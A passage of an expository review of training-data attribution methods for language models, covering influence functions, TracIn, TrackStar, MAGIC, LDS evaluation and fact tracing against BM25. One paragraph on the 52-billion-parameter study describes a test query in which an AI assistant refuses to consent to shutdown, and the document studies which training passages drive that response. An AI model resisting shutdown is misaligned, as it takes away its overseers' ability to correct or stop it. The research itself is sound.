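We add this up over every step that used z to get the document's score. If we use the actual falls in loss and train on one example at a time, the scores of all documents add up to the total fall in the query's loss during training.

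Leave-one-out instead measures what would happen without the document. When two documents both give 1869, leave-one-out may credit neither, but TracIn can credit both, because training on each made the answer more probable. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage. But TracIn counts only the immediate effect of each training step, so it misses cases where an early document changed what the model learned from later ones.

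Nobody saves the weights after every step of a long training run, so the practical version uses a few saved copies, called checkpoints:

η₁ · ∇ℓ(q; θ₁) · ∇ℓ(z; θ₁) + … + ηₖ · ∇ℓ(q; θₖ) · ∇ℓ(z; θₖ)

This treats the model as if it had trained on each document once between checkpoints, with the weights it had at the later one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), researchers often use only the last checkpoint. That may be a poor choice. In a test on handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full scores better than the last checkpoint did, because the gradients had become small by the end.

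Documents with unusually large gradients can also rank near the top for almost any query. TrackStar, a method designed to search an entire corpus, removes this advantage (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2024). It divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, and applies an approximate inverse Hessian. It then scales every gradient to length 1, so the score measures only whether two gradients point in similar directions. The approximate Hessian includes gradients from the test questions as well as the training data, because the top results otherwise tended to resemble the questions in wording.

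TrackStar can store each passage's compressed gradient and reuse it for every later query. But the normalised score no longer estimates how much an answer's probability would fall without the passage. Two passages whose gradients point the same way get the same score, even if one moved the weights much further.

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar on a model with 8 billion weights and its full training corpus of 160 billion tokens, split into 365 million passages. They couldn't retrain the model for each test, so they trained the finished model for one more step on a passage that TrackStar ranked highly and measured the change in the answer's probability. This shows whether more training on the passage makes the answer more likely, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model would have failed if the passage had been left out of its training.

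### Sampling nearby weights

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single set of trained weights θ̂ with many nearby sets that also fit the data. To sample these sets, they continue training with random noise while pulling the weights back towards θ̂. At each sample they record the loss on the document and the loss on the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, deleting the document would probably raise the loss on the query, and the covariance of the two losses estimates the size of that increase.

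In the mean-fitting example, the cloud without the pull is a bell curve centred on 5 with variance 1/6. The covariance between the estimate and the loss on 9 is −4/3, which equals the change that the influence function predicts. Kreer and colleagues prove that the classical formula is the leading term of theirs whenever the Hessian has an inverse, but their formula is also defined when the Hessian has none.

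Each sample requires running the model on every document and query under study. Sampling takes less compute than EK-FAC for a few queries or for scoring individual tokens, but more for many queries over long lists of documents. More samples should in principle reduce the error, whereas EK-FAC's independence assumptions cause errors that more data can't remove. However, sampling from the cloud around a large network is difficult. The amount of noise and the strength of the pull also help define the score, and researchers don't yet have a rigorous way to choose them.

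### The 52-billion-parameter study

Before 2023, researchers had used influence functions only on models with up to about 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. In most of their experiments, they searched at least 10 million passages, which was only a fraction of the training data.

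In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. The 20 most influential passages for the smallest model shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this response but little else, and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. For an arithmetic problem about selling clips, a top passage for the smallest model was a legal text about elevator clips, while one for the largest contained a step-by-step calculation of an average. English passages also had more influence on Korean and Turkish translations of a query in larger models.

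The contrast was smaller for simple facts. When the query was that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, highly ranked passages for both the smallest and the largest model contained that information. But a passage had noticeable influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer.

The scores also suggest that most responses have no single source. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. An extra copy of a passage rarely raised a response's estimated probability by more than about 10%. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) concluded that the models did not appear to be reciting individual training examples.

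Nobody checked these rankings by retraining the models. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the adjusted target on small networks and, for five queries, on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC did about as well as the slower iterative method and better than a plain dot product of gradients. The findings about the 52-billion-parameter model therefore depend on a method they had validated only on much smaller models, and against the adjusted target rather than the effect of deleting training data.

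The trend towards more abstract passages is plausible, since it appeared in several unrelated queries, but Grosse and colleagues filtered the examples they displayed. They generally left out passages whose influence came from just a few tokens. These passages often looked irrelevant, but the researchers didn't know whether they were errors or real effects. They scored models that had only been through pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Many of the responses came from a larger assistant with further training, so the scores can't be used to explain why that assistant gave one response rather than another.

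### What current tools can handle

Chang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a compressed-gradient method can search a full corpus for an 8-billion-parameter model, but searches of that size still take a lot of computation. In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods using Bergson, a software library for influence functions. They trained much smaller models and still scored only a sample of about 5 million sentences for each test. They left out EK-FAC's final correction because it had not clearly improved their results. They also left out methods such as MAGIC, which follow the training run more closely but scale poorly to many queries. In a 2026 conference paper, Kreer and colleagues said Bayesian influence functions were limited to models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of text.

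All these methods need the model's weights and its training documents. A company can use them on its own models, and outside researchers can use them on models whose developers publish both. Users of commercial chatbots usually have neither, so they cannot check an answer's training sources this way.

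## Do influence scores predict what removing the data would do?

Researchers can test a document's influence score by retraining the model without that document, at least when the model is small. Removing one document among millions usually changes an answer less than the randomness of training does, so most tests remove many documents at once and check whether the sum of their scores predicts the change.

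### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it in five steps:

1. Draw many random sets of training examples to remove, all the same size, for instance 1% of the data.
2. For each set, train a model on the remaining examples and record its output on a query, such as the loss on the answer "1869".
3. For each set, predict that output by adding up the influence scores of the removed examples.
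4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs.
5. Repeat this for other queries and average the results.

The rank correlation is 1 if both lists have the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For m removals without ties, it is

1 − 6 · (d₁² + … + dₘ²) / (m(m² − 1))

where each d is the difference between a removal's two ranks. Suppose a method predicts that four removals will raise the loss by 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the actual rises are 0.05, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.01. The first two are in the wrong order, so the correlation is 1 − 6 · 2/60 = 0.8. This is a high score, although most of the predictions are several times too large. The LDS tests only whether a method puts the removals in the right order.

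LDS values from different papers are often not comparable, because the researchers remove different amounts of data. Predicting the effect of removing half the data is much harder than predicting the effect of removing 1%, because influence functions treat the model's response as linear, which is less accurate for larger removals. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses published results from 100 retrainings of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each on a random half of a collection of Wikipedia articles, so competing methods can be compared on the same test without repeating the retraining.

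Random removals also differ from what most users of attribution have in mind, which is removing the documents a method ranks highest for one answer. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Their method makes two versions of a finished model, one trained slightly towards an answer and one trained slightly away from it, and ranks the training passages by how much their loss differs between the two. They trained a small model on 2 million tokens from old books, removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages for an answer, and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the answer rose more than when they removed the passages chosen by TrackStar or by keyword search. Retraining takes so much compute that they tested only four answers.

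### Early doubts

Koh and Liang found a good match between influence scores and retraining on a network with 2,616 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this held for other networks. They started with one that classified irises by their measurements and was small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. The accuracy of the scores also varied a lot from one query to another. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the retraining results were too noisy to be a reliable check on the scores.

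Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

- The formula describes an adjustment to the finished model. Retraining starts from the initial weights and may end at a different minimum.
- Damping, which makes the Hessian invertible, also holds the adjusted weights close to the original ones.
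- Developers stop training early. If they resume it without one document, the model also goes on learning from all the others.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement in every neural network that Bae and colleagues tested. They use the word "gaps" rather than "errors" for these three because each reflects a difference in what is being estimated. Influence functions come much closer to the adjusted target that Grosse and colleagues later used for large language models. The table gives rank correlations between influence scores and three measured effects of deleting single images of handwritten digits.

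| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | Adjusted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each network had only 20 deletions, so the individual figures are rough, but the first column is close to zero throughout. Bae and colleagues argue that the adjusted target is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful for finding out whether a model would have learned a date without a particular page, because that question concerns training without the page from the start.

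In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They blamed the approximate Hessian and incomplete fine-tuning, and also argued that changes in a model's weights do not reliably predict changes in its behaviour.

### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids the assumption that training has reached a minimum. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates the result with respect to the data. Give each training example i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if we remove it. The final model's loss on a query is then a function f of all these weights. The effect of removing a set S of examples is approximately

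−(sum of ∂f/∂wᵢ over the examples i in S)

with the derivatives taken at the point where every weight is 1. The classical influence function estimates these derivatives from the finished model. MAGIC computes them exactly.

A model with a single weight θ shows how this works. It starts at θ = 0 and takes two training steps of size 1/2, first on the number 4 and then on the number 8, with the loss ½(θ − z)² for each number z. The first step moves θ to 2, and the second moves it to 5. If the two numbers have weights w₁ and w₂, the final value is

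θ = 2w₁ + 4w₂ − w₁w₂

At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the derivatives are 1 and 3, so MAGIC would correctly predict a final value of 4 without the first number and 2 without the second. TracIn would count the full distance of 2 that the first number moved θ at the time, even though the second step halved that effect. Removing both numbers leaves θ at 0, but MAGIC predicts 5 − 1 − 3 = 1, because adding up the derivatives ignores the term w₁w₂, even though each derivative is exact.

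For a real network, MAGIC works backwards from the end of training. It starts with the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final weights. At each step, it computes how much each example in that step's batch affected the loss through that update, then passes the gradient back to the step before. This requires the model's state at every step. A long run has too many states to store, so MAGIC saves a few and recomputes the others as needed. In practice, one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

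MAGIC's predictions are far more accurate than those of earlier methods. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, on examples of instructions and responses. They then predicted what its loss on exam questions would be if random sets of 1% of the examples were removed. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. For a classifier of small photographs, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the earlier methods 0.25. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off that the researchers had to rescale them to fit on the same graph.

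The Gemma test used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so it covered neither pretraining nor fine-tuning of all the model's weights. The predictions also become less accurate as more data is removed, and are noticeably worse at 20% than at 1%. The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that doubling a change in how much an example counts in training about doubles the change in the result. Many standard procedures are not. Ilyas and Engstrom often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and starting from there, but they then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

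### Many answers at once

MAGIC needs a separate pass back through training for each answer. That may be acceptable for a single serious error, but not for every answer a chatbot gives. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can compute the influence scores for a weighted sum of many queries. The method runs several passes with different sums, then estimates each query's own scores from the results.

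They tested this with 500 queries and 50 backward passes, a tenth of what MAGIC would need. When they removed 1% of the data, the LDS was 0.34 for an image classifier and 0.39 for a language model with 92 million weights that they had fine-tuned on children's stories. Exact MAGIC scored 0.91 and 0.995 in the same tests. Doubling the passes to 100 raised the LDS to 0.45 and 0.55. The combined method beat the other low-compute methods they compared it with, but it was much less accurate than exact MAGIC.

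Chen and colleagues also found that estimating the scores most accurately and getting the best LDS require different combinations of queries. With 100 passes, one version recovered the image classifier's full table of influence scores with a relative error of 16%, but its LDS was 0.34. Some queries have much larger scores than others, so a method can get a small overall error by estimating the larger scores well, while the LDS weights every query equally. A user with one question would care more about accuracy for that question than about the overall error.

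### Longer runs

Pretraining takes many more steps than these fine-tuning runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small language models that they trained from scratch on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, simple facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and lines of computer code. They tested the models on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in the training data.

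MAGIC failed on the full training run of a model with 86 million weights. As it worked backwards through training, the gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% at every step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and about 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the gradient's size kept the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. Each figure comes from 12 retrainings, too few to distinguish it from chance.

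The growth is probably more than a numerical problem. If the gradient is that large, the straight-line approximation predicts that tiny changes early in training will have enormous effects, far larger than any possible change in the real model's loss. A better way of storing large numbers would therefore not be enough to make the scores accurate.

Lee and colleagues had much more success with short stretches of training. They took a saved copy of a model with 152 million weights, trained it for another 100 steps and attributed only the effects of those steps. They did this at four stages, from before the model could solve any of the problems to when it could solve most of them. They checked each stage with 48 retrainings, and the typical LDS was at least 0.99 at three stages and at least 0.86 at the fourth. A simple dot product of gradients from one checkpoint scored close to zero on the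 same tests. On the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps, but they also changed the batch size, so the length may not have been the only cause.

A high score on a 100-step window shows that an example in those steps affected the model just afterwards. It does not show whether the model had already learned the skill from earlier examples or would have learned it from later ones anyway.

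The rankings also applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with other random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the correlation between the rankings was never above 0.09. The patterns by family did carry over between runs. Worked examples and simple facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. They were just as common among the most harmful 5%, so the scores show that the model was sensitive to these families, but not that every example in them helped.

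Removing whole families gave a clearer result. The researchers continued training from a point where the skill was just appearing, leaving out one family at a time. The model solved 148 of the 200 problems when they left out a random selection of blocks, 126 when they left out the simple facts, and none when they left out the worked examples. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them for the format as much as for the arithmetic. For this model, the evidence supports a claim such as "the skill depended on worked examples" much better than a claim about any particular example.

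### Matching the optimiser

MAGIC differentiates through the model's actual training updates. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that methods using less compute to follow the training run often assume plain gradient descent, in which each weight moves in proportion to its current gradient. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which carries over momentum from earlier steps and scales each weight's movement according to the recent size of its gradients. An example can therefore keep affecting the updates after its own step, and affect some weights more than it would under plain gradient descent.

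Deng and colleagues derived a version for the AdamW optimiser and compared both versions with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia text, using the version that matched the optimiser raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried (the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step). For Llama 3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

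Most of the remaining error came from using a linear approximation for each update. The approximation is worse for larger steps, and its errors accumulate over later steps, so examples from late in training are easier to attribute than early ones. This fits the contrast between short windows and full runs in *MathaMAGICal*, although Deng and colleagues did not study MAGIC itself. They also found a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. On small image networks, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, so it could perhaps be used to flag unreliable attribution scores.

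### Which model is the attribution about?

Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, a document may matter in one training run and not in the next. Ilyas and Engstrom separate this problem from ordinary inaccuracy by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into two terms:

(prediction − average result)² + variance of the result between runs

The expected squared error of a prediction has two parts. The reducible error is the squared difference between the prediction and the average loss of the retrained models, and a better method can make it smaller. The irreducible error is the variance in loss among those models, which comes from randomness that no score for a document can account for. Suppose that models retrained without page 2 have an average loss of 2.0 on "1869", with a standard deviation of 0.3. A method that predicts 2.1 has an expected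 squared error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A perfect prediction of the average would still have an error of 0.09.

MAGIC removes the second term by holding the randomness fixed. The retrained model starts from the same weights and sees the same examples in the same order, except for the missing ones. MAGIC's scores of 0.96 and 0.97 therefore measure how well it predicts what this particular model would have done without a document. TRAK and EK-FAC aim to predict how models trained without the document tend to behave, so the comparison put them at a disadvantage, though that alone may not explain why their scores were close to chance.

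The right choice depends on why someone wants the attribution. An engineer investigating an error in a deployed chatbot wants to know about that chatbot. The average over runs is more suitable for deciding payments. Worledge and colleagues require a payment scheme to give the same result each time it runs, and it would be odd for an author's income to depend on how the developer happened to shuffle the data. In principle, researchers could calculate this average by applying MAGIC to multiple runs, but they would have to pay for all of them. They would also need a large number of runs if the scores for single blocks are as unrelated between runs as in *MathaMAGICal*.

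Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that even the average result leaves out too much. They propose predicting how removing a document would change the whole distribution of results over training runs. In one example, they fit curves to a small set of points. Removing one point shifts the average prediction the most, while removing another barely shifts the average but makes the predictions vary much more from run to run. They point out that the LDS only tests how well a method ranks effects on the average, so it would not reflect the second point's importance.

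They also suggest that the poor results for single deletions may come from noise rather than a fault in the influence scores. If removing a document shifts the average loss by 0.01, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, we would need about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it to bring the standard error of the estimated shift down to half the size of the shift. An influence function could therefore predict the average shift correctly and still show almost no correlation with the results of a handful of retrainings. A low correlation doesn't always mean the formula has failed, but nobody can confirm the score for a single document without a great deal of retraining.

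Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give influence functions some theoretical support. They prove that, under certain conditions, differentiating through a long enough training run gives the same result as the influence function, apart from changes in directions where the loss is flat. The proof allows for more than one minimum, but it assumes that training settles at one as the step size shrinks, which is not how large language models usually finish training. Their experiments used small networks, including one that predicted the strength of concrete.

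*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a statistical test, in which a document has more influence the more easily an observer could tell, from the results of training, whether it was in the training data. In the paper's example, removing one harmful document always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point, but only in one training run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but a developer who trains once would do better to remove the first document, and one who trains many times and keeps the best model would do better to remove the second.

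The score, μ, is the distance between two bell curves with standard deviation 1 that are as hard to tell apart as the results with and without the document. An observer who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm would detect a document with μ = 1 about 26% of the time, and one with μ = 3 about 91% of the time. To estimate μ without repeated retraining, the method compares the query's gradient with the gradients of batches with and without the document at many points during training. This assumes that variation within a training run is a good substitute for variation between runs.

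Panda and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B by adding 50 slanted responses about Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. The method placed more than 60% of these in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for an earlier method that averages gradient similarities. Its scores also varied less between three training runs. But the researchers only checked whether the method found examples they had planted. They did not remove the top-ranked examples and retrain the model, so the test doesn't show that the scores predict how large the effect of removal would be.

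### The largest models anyone has checked

Influence functions predict the results of retraining well for simple models such as logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum. MAGIC also does so for a model of about 2 billion weights fine-tuned with LoRA, for one training run and small random removals. The evidence on pretraining comes from much smaller models.

Sindlinger and colleagues observe that earlier evaluations of influence functions on pretraining data did not check whether high-scoring examples had properties relevant to the output. In removal experiments with GPT-2-type models and up to 5.6 billion tokens of text, they also checked whether influence functions gave high scores to the examples that taught a fact or a grammatical construction. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, though they did not always contain the fact or construction. This is useful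 evidence that high scores go to the right kind of data, but the researchers did not test whether the scores predict how much the output would change.

None of these studies uses retraining to check influence scores for the pretraining data of a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Grosse et al. and Chang et al. studied larger models but did not check their scores by retraining without the documents. An LDS based on 100 retrained models would take about as much compute as 100 pretraining runs.

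A developer could feasibly repeat the short-window test on a large model, because 48 retrainings of 100 steps each add only 4,800 steps per window, a small part of a long pretraining run. The test would show whether the scores are accurate for the documents in those 100 steps, but it would not identify the source of a date that first appeared in training hundreds of thousands of steps earlier and then appeared again in many other documents.

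## Are the documents that state a fact the ones that taught it?

To find out where a model learned that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, most people would search its training data for documents that say so. A keyword search can find these documents without access to the model, and often does so better than influence methods. Either the influence methods are missing the documents that taught the fact, or models learn facts partly from documents that don't state them.

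In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) named this problem fact tracing and built a benchmark for it. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences and picked out facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They reasoned that the sentences stating such a fact must have taught it to the model. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank. A method gets 1 for a fact if a sentence stating it comes first in the method's ranking, 1/2 if the highest such sentence comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all the facts.

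Word search scored 0.78. TracIn, which compares the gradients of documents and queries, scored 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, and the best combination of model-based methods scored 0.68. The model-based methods had an easier task, because they only had to rank a few hundred sentences that included all the right ones.

### How word search ranks documents

The word search in these tests is BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents. It ignores word order and meaning. Each word of the query adds to a document's score by

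IDF · c(k + 1) / (c + k · (1 − b + b · length / average length))

where c is the number of times the word appears in the document. The IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. For a word that appears in n of N documents, it is ln(1 + (N − n + ½)/(n + ½)). The constants k and b, often about 1.5 and 0.75, limit how much a document gains from repeating a word or from being long.

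Suppose "Suez" appears in 100 of a million documents and "opened" in 100,000. Their IDFs are 9.2 and 2.3, so a document of average length that contains each word once scores 11.5. If it contained "Suez" ten times, that word's part of the score would rise only from 9.2 to about 20.

Because BM25 compares only words, it can give a high rank to a document that contradicts the query. In one example from *FASTTRACK* (2024), the query was a claim that a company's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month, and BM25's second result put the figure at over 95 million. BM25 also did much worse when the researchers paraphrased the queries.

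Benchmarks that reduce the shared wording therefore tend to favour influence methods. Akyürek and colleagues built a second dataset of made-up entities that each had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". TracIn scored 1.00 on it and BM25 scored 0.88. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaced names in the training documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. For Llama-3.1-8B, ranking documents by the direction of their gradients placed 63% of the supporting documents in the top 50, compared with 31% for BM25. But comparing the model's internal representations of the texts did equally well without gradients, and a plain dot product of gradients placed only 23% there.

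Part of BM25's lead therefore comes from the wording of the benchmarks, but it still leads with ordinary wording, even on a full training corpus. When Chang and colleagues searched such a corpus for the sources of 5,415 facts, BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 and TrackStar, their gradient-based method, had 0.34. TrackStar was better at finding passages that influenced the model. One more training step on a passage from its top ten raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for BM25's passages.

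Training on Wikipedia sentences that an existing dataset had matched to each fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, less than the 0.90 points from training on the text TrackStar chose. But a finished model may learn little from a sentence stating a fact it already knows, even if similar sentences taught it that fact earlier.

### When only known documents could have taught the fact

A cleaner test uses facts that a model could have learned only from known documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces such a benchmark, called CATT. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights, on invented facts. In one task, the documents describe made-up functions that always return the same value, and the model must give the output of one of them. In another, the documents describe rules for sending objects to different queues, such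 as a rule about stalled vehicles. The test questions use wording that never appears in the training documents.

For each fact, the researchers counted how many of its N documents a method ranked in its top N. With 50 facts in the function task, TRAK found about 90% of the documents when each fact had one and less than 10% when each had 50. The share found by EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian, fell from 70% to 45%. The researchers then added distractors, documents that imitated the wording of the questions but described other functions. TRAK then found almost none of the right documents, while BM25 still found almost all of them because they contained the functions' distinctive names.

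The influence methods failed on this benchmark, because redundancy could justify a low score for each of the 50 documents but not a rank below documents about other functions.

The researchers traced much of the failure to how the methods combine token scores. A document's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, and usually only a few tokens contain the fact. Suppose a document has 100 tokens. If the answer token has an influence score of 2 and the rest have 0, the document's average is 0.02. An irrelevant document whose tokens all score 0.03 would rank above it. If we average only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, the relevant document gets 0.2 and the irrelevant one still gets 0.03.

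The usual loss, −log p for a token with probability p, makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which shrinks as the model learns the token. The researchers replaced this loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient is the same without that factor. If a trained model gives the answer token in a fact-stating document a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth as large as the log-odds gradient.

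The two changes worked much better together than separately. In one setting with distractors and 50 documents per fact, a plain dot product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, changing the loss instead raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across six methods and all the tasks, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

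Even with these fixes, EK-FAC's average recall on the queue rules with 50 facts rose only from 19% to 55%, while BM25 found every document. The best number of tokens to keep also varied between tasks, and someone tracing a real answer has no list of correct documents to help them choose it. All the answers were single tokens, and all the facts came from fine-tuning, so the results may not hold for longer answers or for facts learned in pretraining.

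### Learning a fact from other text

Removal experiments suggest that a model's knowledge of a fact also depends on documents that don't state it. In 2023, Park and colleagues separately removed three sets of training examples from the Wikipedia benchmark, fine-tuned the model again on the rest each time, and measured its accuracy on facts it had previously known. Removing every example labelled as stating those facts lowered accuracy by 12%, and removing BM25's top-ranked examples lowered it by 10%. Removing TRAK's top-ranked examples lowered it by 34%, even though TRAK was much worse than BM25 at finding the labelled examples.

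They suggest two ways for a model to learn a fact without reading it. A model could combine "The largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza is a city in Egypt" to work out that the largest pyramid is in Egypt. It could also generalize from a pattern, using a sentence saying that people from Bulgaria are Bulgarian to infer that people from Korea are Korean.

The CATT researchers repeated the test with stricter controls. For each method, they removed 11,522 of about 1.56 million examples and compared the results with models retrained on all the data. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on 50 facts, and what share of the examples stating those facts each method removed.

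| Examples removed | Fall in accuracy | Share of fact-stating examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| All those labelled as stating the facts | 9 | 100% |
| BM25's top choices | 15 | 76% |
| TRAK's top choices, original version | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK's top choices, log-odds version | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC's top choices, original version | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC's top choices, log-odds version | 44 | 27% |

The original TRAK did much worse in the new test than in Park and colleagues' experiment. The reason is unclear, because the new test used one model instead of averaging over ten, removed a different number of examples, and used a different baseline. But the corrected TRAK and both versions of EK-FAC found examples that mattered far more to accuracy than the ones stating the facts.

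Many of these examples seem to have taught the model a general kind of answer. Removing the examples chosen by the log-odds methods also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 8 to 15 points, while accuracy on other types of facts hardly changed. For example, a model that had seen fewer sentences about people's birthplaces might answer fewer birthplace questions correctly.

These results don't show how the model first learned the facts. Its pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, so it may have partly learned many of the answers before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may mostly have taught it how to give them. If the sentences stating a fact are removed from the fine-tuning data, that earlier learning remains.

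Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by training models from scratch. Filtering out fact-bearing sentences lowered accuracy by 3.7 and 3.2 points, which is about a fifth and a sixth of the 18.8% and 20.5% scored by the models trained on the unfiltered text. Removing the sentences that contained a grammatical construction had a much larger effect. In the bigger models, it brought accuracy down to chance or below for three of the four constructions they tested.

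An influence function ranked sentences for each fact that the Wikipedia model had learned and the filtered model had not. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact, 66% mentioned just one of its two halves, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Other highly ranked sentences expressed the same relation about something else, for instance by naming the capital of Germany.

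Sentences that mention half of a fact are far more common in the corpus than sentences that mention both halves, so it doesn't follow that they supply two thirds of a fact. The filter had also removed many of the sentences that mention half, and some of the lost facts may have depended on those. Some of the rankings also look like side effects of the method. About 22% of the highly ranked sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight.

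Chang and colleagues found a similar mixture in their much larger model. For moderately common facts, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names in it. The top passage for a Dutch writer's native language said that he was born in Amsterdam, from which a model could guess Dutch. The top passage for the city where Alemayehu Shumye, an Ethiopian man, died was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed Addis Ababa from the first name. Other results were probably noise, such as a podcast about comics for the city where Cadillac was founded.

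Mistakes have sources of this kind too. The model got 1,592 of the questions wrong, and for 28.5% of those, TrackStar found a passage supporting the model's answer. Often the answer was a reasonable alternative, as when the model called Ricky Gervais an actor and the dataset listed him as a comedian. More of the passages only partly matched the question, which suggests the model was guessing from names and associations. A developer who looked only for documents stating the error would miss these partial matches.

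The gap between influence and support narrowed as models grew. TrackStar ranked passages that state the fact higher for larger models and for models with more training. This may be because better models guess less and rely more on documents that give the answer.

Reasoning problems depend even less on documents that contain the answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For 30–55% of factual questions, depending on the model, a document containing the answer was among the 500 most influential. This hardly ever happened for reasoning problems. Their influential documents tended to demonstrate a procedure, such as a formula or a piece of code for finding the slope of a line, and the same documents tended to influence different problems of the same type. Nobody has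 retrained models of this size to check the rankings, but we would expect them if the models had learned a method, because a document that works out a different slope can teach the method just as well as one that contains the answer.

### What a matching passage shows

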